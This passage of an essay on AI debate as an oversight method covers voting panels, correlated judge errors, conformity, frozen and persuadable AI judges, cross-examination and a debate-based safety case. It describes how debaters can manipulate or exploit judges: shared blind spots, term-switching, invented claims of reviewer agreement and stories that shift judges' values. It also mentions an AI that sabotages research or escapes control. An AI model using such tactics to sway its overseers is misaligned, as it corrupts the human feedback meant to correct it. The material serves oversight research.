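Both improvements were statistically significant (p = .028), but they measure the effect of debate on groups that vote, not the effect of voting. In the three sets of participants from which the researchers drew the groups, between 54.3% and 63.0% of people were right after reading a debate on their own. Weighting votes by confidence led only two more groups to the right answer than a simple majority did, and the 95% interval for its 65.3% accuracy runs from about 54% to 75%. The results therefore don't show that three people voting do better than one.

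The members' prior beliefs made a large difference. Weighted groups were right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief about the topic, and 44.4% when most had started with the mistaken one. Debate had raised these figures from 72.2% and 19.4%, respectively.

Weighting verdicts by confidence could also backfire in training, because it rewards a debater for making the judges who side with it more certain. Consultants made people more certain without making them more accurate. Among AI judges, *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that confidence did not predict which verdicts would survive a challenge. AISI lists confidence weighting as an open research question.

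### When panel members share an error

The mathematical case for voting, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time.

Suppose a debater now learns a trick that fools most people. Each judge is right 90% of the time on the half of the questions where the trick doesn't work, and 30% of the time on the half where it does. A single judge's average accuracy is still 60%.

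| Judges | Right without the trick | Right with the trick | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 56.2% |

Adding judges to a panel makes it worse against a trick that fools each judge more often than not. If a trick fools each judge 70% of the time, independently of the others, it wins a majority of seven judges 87% of the time, so training would reward it more reliably. A panel still protects against a weakness that only one member has, because fooling that member alone doesn't win the verdict. Training against a panel therefore favours arguments that exploit weaknesses most members share.

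Developers can estimate how much their judges' errors overlap, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did for AI judges. They let the chance $q$ of judging a question correctly vary from question to question:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Let $p$ be the judges' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $q$ the chance that a judge is right on a given case. The accuracy of a three-judge majority is the average of $3q^2 - 2q^3$ over all cases. With $p$ at 0.6 and $\rho$ at 0.7, the majority is right 60.3% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than a single judge.

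A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for AI judges. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model repeatedly on one benchmark, $\rho$ was about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen models. One small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. Mixing models did not make their errors independent either. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models check solutions against reference answers, and the best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

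If panel members read the same debates, judge drift can create an overlap between them that wasn't there at the start. Developers could give them different debates for most of their work and bring them together only for votes that need a panel. This would not help if every debater in the training run used the same arguments.

### Panels that discuss the debate

If judges deliberate, one might point out a trick that the others missed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 127 people who had read a debate alone then joined a text chat with one to three other participants and a neutral coordinator, for between three and ten minutes. Before the chat, 80 had the right answer (63.0%), and afterwards 79 did (62.2%). Seven people had switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The chats did not make people more accurate, though longer ones might. When people instead deliberated with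 two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues controlled what AI judges believed by writing a true or a false general belief about the topic into each model's standing instructions. Debate pushed single Claude Sonnet 4 judges further towards the planted belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the false one, while the overall average barely changed.

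That pattern resembles the biased assimilation that Lord, Ross and Lepper found in students, but it may have a simpler cause. The model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective and also to change its mind if given strong enough reasons, and a model might resolve that conflict by staying in role. The result also varied between models. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

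The researchers then formed panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges in which two held one belief and the third held the other. Half the panels had a mistaken majority by design, so overall accuracy started near 50%. Requiring the panels to reach a consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Part of the explanation is conformity, the tendency to adopt the group's view whether or not it is right. When panels did not have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When panels had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Lone judges who were right also gave in more often than lone judges who were wrong, though in panels of three this difference could be due to chance.

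Giving way to a majority is often sensible when its members reached the same answer independently, because their agreement is better evidence than one person's answer. Two copies of a model with the same planted belief are hardly more evidence than one copy. In panels of seven made up of several models with different personal backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be chance. Diverse panels of three showed no clear benefit.

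Carro and colleagues varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could have produced the gain. They also didn't test diverse panels that voted without discussion. Laddha and colleagues found that discussion made their small models less accurate in every arrangement they tried.

Conformity can also hide drift. Suppose two of three judges have raised the weight they give usefulness from 0.4 to 0.6, and the third has not. If the third gives in during the discussion, the developers see a unanimous vote for full information. Recording each judge's vote privately before the discussion would preserve the disagreement.

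### What freezing an AI judge protects

Freezing an AI judge's weights stops it from drifting between debates, as long as it starts each debate with no record of the earlier ones. A judge that keeps notes, or handles many debates in one long conversation, can drift even with frozen weights.

Freezing a judge also fixes the standard of the people who supplied its training data. If they put a weight of 0.4 on usefulness, the judge will keep applying a weight close to 0.4. If the developers collected the data after the raters had drifted to 0.52, freezing preserves the drift. Developers who want the standard from before the debates must therefore train the judge on verdicts from that time. They also have to accept the judge's blind spots, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed how far a model can exploit such blind spots in a frozen judge.

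An opponent may limit how far an AI agent can exploit a frozen judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with images in which a frozen judge became less accurate under consultancy as the agent grew more capable, but not under debate. When the judge trained alongside the agents, debate was only about as good as consultancy. However, debate with the frozen judge was barely better than combining the judge's own verdicts on random parts of each image, so the opponent may have contributed little beyond making the judge harder to exploit.

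Developers who use a frozen judge that runs on another company's model will have to replace it if that company retires the model. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes or releases of AI judges in 18 tests and found a reliable improvement in only two, both between the smallest Qwen model and the next size up. A newer judge may therefore have different biases without being more accurate. Before switching, developers should run both judges on the same saved debates and examine the verdicts that differ, because the new judge may apply a different standard.

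### How persuadable an AI judge should be

A frozen judge starts every debate in the same state, but arguments can and should still move it during the debate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) compares this with the role of a court. To give a fair hearing, a judge has to be open to persuasion, but still decide the case on its merits rather than always side with the better advocate.

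They tested 20 AI judges, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. The 15 cases came from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and in each of them the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. Each test then gave the AI judge one argument per side, from different advocates assigned at random, so an advocate would win about half the time before a judge who ignored the arguments. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

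$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, this is 50/200, or 0.25. The highest possible value is 0.5.

Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of cases. Stronger advocates may have won partly because they made better legal points. In each of eight matchups between two copies of the same advocate, the copy that had seen a summary of the real case's arguments won slightly more often.

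A low persuadability score can mean that a judge resists persuasion or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the parties, and in about 80% when it read an argument for only one side. Gemini 3 Pro also scored low. Google had withdrawn it by the time of the follow-up tests, so the researchers used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At its higher reasoning setting, that model changed its verdict in 11% of swapped cases and at most 10% of one-sided cases. Developers choosing a judge to freeze should run all three tests.

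In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle said that a persuadable judge favors whoever can afford the best advocates. In debate training, the two sides are usually copies of one model, so they differ little in skill, and the judge instead favors whichever answer is easier to argue for.

AI judges are easier to persuade when no opponent argues against the persuader. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, describes tests of nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic. The researchers asked each model for a verdict and then challenged it. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and an AI persuader that adapted to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91%. Most changes were away from the right answer. The researchers had picked cases on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the rates would be lower in ordinary cases.

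Repeating a question is not enough to find such weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine models when the researchers asked again, added random characters to its instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. It changed 2% of its verdicts in those tests but 44% under sustained pressure. Among the scripted objections, the most effective at first was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. A debater could invent support in the same way, so debaters should never be able to tell the judge how others have voted.

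The Meta researchers also found that verdicts were more stable when several models had agreed beforehand. Similarly, in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, 43% of verdicts changed under pressure when the judges had first agreed, compared with 75% when they had not. A panel of AI judges can therefore be worth its cost even if voting adds no accuracy, because split votes show developers which debates they should send to people. Agreement is less reassuring if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

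### Who chooses the judges

The choice of judges can decide a verdict before the debate begins. Suppose that in the medical example, doctors tend to give usefulness a weight of 0.4 and patients tend to give it 0.6. With the original scores, a panel of two doctors and a patient chooses referral, while a panel of two patients and a doctor chooses full information. This happens because the member with the middle weight decides a majority vote between two answers. Adding judges would give a steadier estimate of what a group prefers, but it wouldn't determine which group the developers should ask.

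Confidence weighting also changes this. One patient who is 95% sure would outvote two doctors who are each 45% sure, even though certainty about a value is not evidence of being right about it. The number of votes needed to win also matters. According to *when consensus acquits*, the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, let courts acquit by a majority of one but required a majority of two to convict. A developer who thinks harmful advice is worse than unhelpful advice could likewise reward full information only when the whole panel supports it.

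Whoever writes the instructions for AI judges chooses the panel. The simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) had different personal profiles, and their decisions in controversial criminal cases often followed ideology or affinity. Writing varied profiles can add diversity, but it also determines how many jurors of each kind vote.

Quality control can unintentionally change a panel. Many teams would drop raters who often disagree with the rest. If most of the judges have drifted towards full information, this rule removes those who haven't, and new recruits have to agree with that majority to keep their jobs. Screening judges on factual questions with known answers avoids this.

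Before the first debate, developers can write down the recruiting rule, the number of votes needed and the grounds for dismissal, then draw judges at random from the chosen group. Random drawing stops developers from picking people whose verdicts they like, but they still have to decide whether to draw from doctors, patients or the general public. People outside the company could make that decision, or at least approve it. If the developers later replace doctors with patients, the target will move from about 0.4 to about 0.6 even though no debater has persuaded anyone, and readers will be able to see from the written rule that the developers caused the change.

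## Setting debate rules and deciding when to stop

All judges have to read what the debaters write, but the debate's rules determine how much they read, which tactics earn reward and what they have to decide. Changing the rules is usually cheaper than recruiting new judges, though a rule that blocks one kind of influence can make another easier.

### Limits on length

Irving and colleagues want statements to be short partly for security. They worry that a very capable system could talk a person into something dangerous, but they think one short sentence is unlikely to do it. A debater who needs many sentences gives the opponent a chance to object after each one. Developers might also notice the first successful attempts, for example if a debater suddenly started winning every debate in which it spoke first. They would notice too late if the first success let the system escape human control.

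Judges can drift without such an attack, because short stories about patients being patronised can shift their priorities over several months. A length limit only reduces how many of these stories fit into each debate.

Word limits have better support as a protection against judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy held steady. However, a word limit may not leave the critic enough words to explain a subtle error. Limits on the solver's answer may do more harm. When the researchers trained a solver to write numbered steps of limited length, with no critic, its accuracy peaked below the baseline's and then fell quickly.

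### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

Short statements also leave room for ambiguity. *Writeup* describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people play the debaters on tricky physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates, in which people wrote freely, didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

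The researchers then made debaters split each argument into two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and argue next about one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters responded by switching between meanings of a term. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, increased displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

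The researchers address this with cross-examination. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment it made the claim, a question such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer will be convenient later. Either answer exposes a false step, and if several copies disagree, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. Developers can create these copies by restoring a saved version of the AI system.

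Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave no accuracy figures. They also found that it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so long or confusing that an opponent who knows they are wrong still can't find the mistake.

One advantage of cross-examination for human judges is that they don't see most of it. In the medical case, a debater might use "caution" to mean protecting patients in one claim and protecting doctors from blame in another, and a question would force the debater to choose one meaning. But cross-examination wouldn't stop a debater who always means the same thing by "caution" and persuades the judge to care less about it.

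### Rewarding a debater who exposes manipulation

Irving and colleagues would tell judges to penalise misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. But a judge who is already won over may not listen. Irving and colleagues foresee a version of this problem, in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may go on believing the convincing one.

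The 8.6-point effect of manipulative rhetoric doesn't settle the question, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent therefore never responded to the new tactics or exposed them.

The rule can work even if judges don't heed every warning. Suppose a debater wins 50% of debates honestly and 59% with manipulation, and loses automatically if the judge accepts an accusation of manipulation. If judges accept true accusations with probability $h$ and never accept false ones, manipulation no longer improves the debater's chance of winning once $h$ is above about 15%, because $0.85 \times 0.59 \approx 0.50$.

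But opponents will also accuse honest debaters if that wins votes. If judges accept false accusations with probability $f$ and opponents always accuse, honesty pays better only when

$$(1-h) \times 0.59 < (1-f) \times 0.50$$

With $h$ at 30% and $f$ at 10%, a manipulator wins 41% of debates and an honest debater wins 45%. If $f$ rises to 20%, the honest debater wins only 40%, and manipulation is again the better strategy. The rule therefore depends on judges telling true accusations from false ones, which the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

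A judge whose values have changed is likely to do badly at this too. Developers could send each accusation to another person, who sees the disputed passage but not the rest of the debate. That should work for an invented quotation, but to assess a moving story, the second person would need a rule, written beforehand, about which appeals to emotion are acceptable.

### Letting the judge's opinion settle

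Irving and colleagues advise against ending a debate when the judge feels sure, since the judge in their holiday example could have felt sure about choosing Bali before hearing about the passport. The debate should be long enough that further argument would no longer change the judge's mind. They suggest testing this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

Developers can ask judges after each statement how likely the first debater is to be right, then average the size of the change across judges. Average changes of 20, 12, 6 and 3 percentage points suggest that opinions are settling. If the changes are 20, 18, 19 and 18 points, each speaker is reversing the previous speaker's effect, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. As with questions before a debate, developers should ask only a random share of the judges.

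A judge can also settle on the wrong verdict. If the weight on usefulness rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after the third statement and stays there, the debate passes the test. Passing shows that more argument of the same kind wouldn't change the verdict, but that would also be true if a debater had thoroughly misled the judge.

If opinions haven't settled, developers can add a round. Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to the critique. With the weakened judge, the reply kept verdicts more accurate during training, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply didn't help in early runs. The solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic. An extra round therefore seems worthwhile for judges who can't follow the dispute without it, but people would have to read more aggressive text each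 time.

### How few judgments a debate needs

Another approach is to ask the judge to decide less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits (single yes-or-no values) a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose Alice writes out a computation with $m$ simple steps, each with two inputs and one output. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, which takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, then checks its two inputs and its output:

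$$\text{bits inspected} \leq \log_2 m + 3$$

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Twenty of them only specify where to look, so the judge makes just one small judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size.

They count what the judge inspects, not what the debaters write, and they assume that Bob can always find the mistake. They leave open how the count changes when debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to answer questions about values. Human judges also need context, and in Barnes and colleagues' debates they sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand the final claim.

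When Bob can't find the mistake, he has to guess. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one at random. If each paper's support depends on a similar breakdown, and so does each item in that one, his chance after three levels is

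$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

The judge decides only the last claim in each debate, but developers would need to run about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

Fewer judgments per debate therefore don't guarantee less exposure. If each final claim takes 30 words, 190 of them come to 5,700 words, about as long as nine or ten of the 600-word debates that Carro and colleagues used. But because the claims are separate, developers can give each one to a different judge, so that nobody reads enough of the argument for it to change their priorities.

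### Keeping values out of the debate

Developers can also limit debates to factual questions and apply value weights that people recorded before training. In the medical case, they would record the weight of 0.4 on usefulness and a rule for turning facts into scores. For example, referral might start with a caution score of 8 and lose one point for every 10% of referred patients who never see a doctor. The debaters then argue only about that share, $x$. Referral's total is

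$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times (8 - 10x) = 6.4 - 6x$$

Full information scores 5.4, so it wins if $x$ is more than about 17%. At 30%, it wins by 5.4 to 4.6.

A debater who persuades the judge that openness matters more now gains nothing, because nobody asks the judge how much it matters. Changes in the judge's values no longer affect the training target unless they affect answers about the share. Results near 17% need care, since a small factual error would reverse them. Li and colleagues' protocol has a similar rule: Bob wins if he shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, as it would be if she claimed that exactly 50 of the 99 papers supported her.

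The separation works here because "never saw a doctor" is fairly easy to check. If the question were how many patients were harmed by being referred, judges would have to decide whether a week of worry counts as harm. A judge who had come to value openness would probably count more of those patients as harmed, and the change in values would enter the calculation as if it were a fact. Developers can define harm in advance, but the definition is itself a value judgment and won't cover every case. A question such as whether an answer was respectful may have hardly any factual part to separate.

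A fixed formula may also combine considerations in the wrong way. Irving and colleagues note that debate handles many considerations well when they combine by something as simple as addition, but may not in general. For example, caution might matter more when the patient is a child. The formula also gives no weight to a consideration nobody listed, such as privacy.

The recorded weight could also be wrong. At a weight of 0.6, full information would score 6.6 and referral at most 5.6, so full information would win whatever the share. If 0.6 is correct, a system that uses 0.4 will wrongly refer people whenever the share is below 17%. No debater can win by pointing this out, because the rules exclude arguments about weights. Developers need to consider those arguments in a separate review, held on dates set in advance, with people who don't judge the training debates.

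### The drift that the safety case leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The safety case would have to establish four claims.

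1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a set limit while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. The company's use of the system can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim requires good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about mistakes that go in one direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that confirmation bias is one source of these. Trial debates with known answers could provide evidence about judges' accuracy, at least on questions that someone can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested only one part of the case, whether debate helps a weaker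 judge recognise correct answers.

Debaters may also seek out the questions that judges get wrong. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting one debater overrule a small share of the human answers, so that the other can win only with an argument that holds up even if that many answers are wrong. It is hard to decide which set of questions this share should be measured over. Judges might have drifted on only 2% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer half their debates towards that 2%.

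For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on retraining the system at regular intervals with the same reward function. This covers drift in the system. If it starts to behave differently on new tasks, it loses debates and training corrects it. It doesn't cover drift in the judges, because a system that keeps learning from judges who have changed will follow them. The two kinds of error add up:

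$$\text{system's error} \leq \text{disagreement with the judges} + \text{judges' error}$$

Suppose the system disagrees with its judges in 1% of cases and the judges are wrong in 2%. The system is then wrong in at most 3% of cases. If the judges' error rate rises to 5% while the disagreement rate stays at 1%, the system could be wrong in up to 6% of cases, and a team that tracks only the disagreement rate would not notice the change.

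The argument doesn't cover changes in values, because Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments. They also describe a second copy of the system that advises the company's researchers, and say this copy needs its own argument about persuasion and overreliance. If the same researchers judge debates, its advice could also affect their verdicts.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for giving too little thought to hazards over a system's whole life. Continued training addresses part of that criticism, but to address it for the judges, developers would need to add a claim that the judges' error rate stays within a limit and support it with regular anchor-set results.

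### When the judges have moved eight points

Suppose a team's judges choose full information in 40% of the anchor set's trade-off questions when they start, 40% after two months, and 48% after four months. Fresh judges choose it 40% of the time throughout. With 20 answers per judge and the same assumptions as before, the team needs about 91 judges in each group to detect a shift of this size reliably. If it has that many, chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift. A news story is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected the fresh judges too.

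The average doesn't show how many majority verdicts have changed. If support for full information on one question rises from 30% to 38%, most judges still prefer referral, but a rise from 46% to 54% reverses the majority. The team should check each question separately, particularly if it rewards debaters according to the majority verdict.

It then has four options, which it can combine.

| Option | Evidence that would justify it | Main risk |
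|---|---|---|
| Pause training on new verdicts | Nobody knows the cause yet, and bad training would be hard to undo | People keep using a system that no longer gets corrections |
| Discard recent verdicts | The team can date the change, and tests point to manipulation | Sound verdicts go too |
| Refit the reward model | On saved debates, it agrees with the changed judges and not with fresh ones | Fresh judges may have missed something |
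| Accept the change | Judges have become more accurate, or fresh judges reach the same view from verified facts | Manipulation that nobody detected becomes part of the target |

A pause is usually the best first step because it is easy to reverse. It can be limited to debates about trade-offs if the judges are as accurate as before on factual questions. But the safety case relies on continued training, so a team whose system is already in use can't simply stop. The team could restrict the system's use, or train briefly against the reward model from month two.

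During the pause, the team gives another group of fresh judges the verified facts from the debates, without the arguments. Suppose 47% of them choose full information. The facts then account for seven of the eight points, and the team has good reason to accept the change, provided someone has checked for important facts the debaters left out.

If only 41% choose it, the facts account for one percentage point. If many of the working judges also withdraw their verdicts when they learn how the debaters chose their stories, the team should discard all the verdicts given since month two. Removing only those in favour of full information would push the target towards referral. The team also has to return the debaters to a saved version from month two, because deleting verdicts doesn't undo the training already done with them. If the reward model has learned from the discarded verdicts, the team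 should refit it using the older verdicts and fresh judges' verdicts on saved debates.

A result of 44% is harder to interpret, because half the shift comes from facts and the rest could be manipulation or a good argument about values. The team can update the factual scores straight away and keep the recorded weight at 0.4 while the people responsible for it hear the judges' reasons. If they decide to raise it, they should record the new number, the date and their reasons before training on trade-offs resumes.
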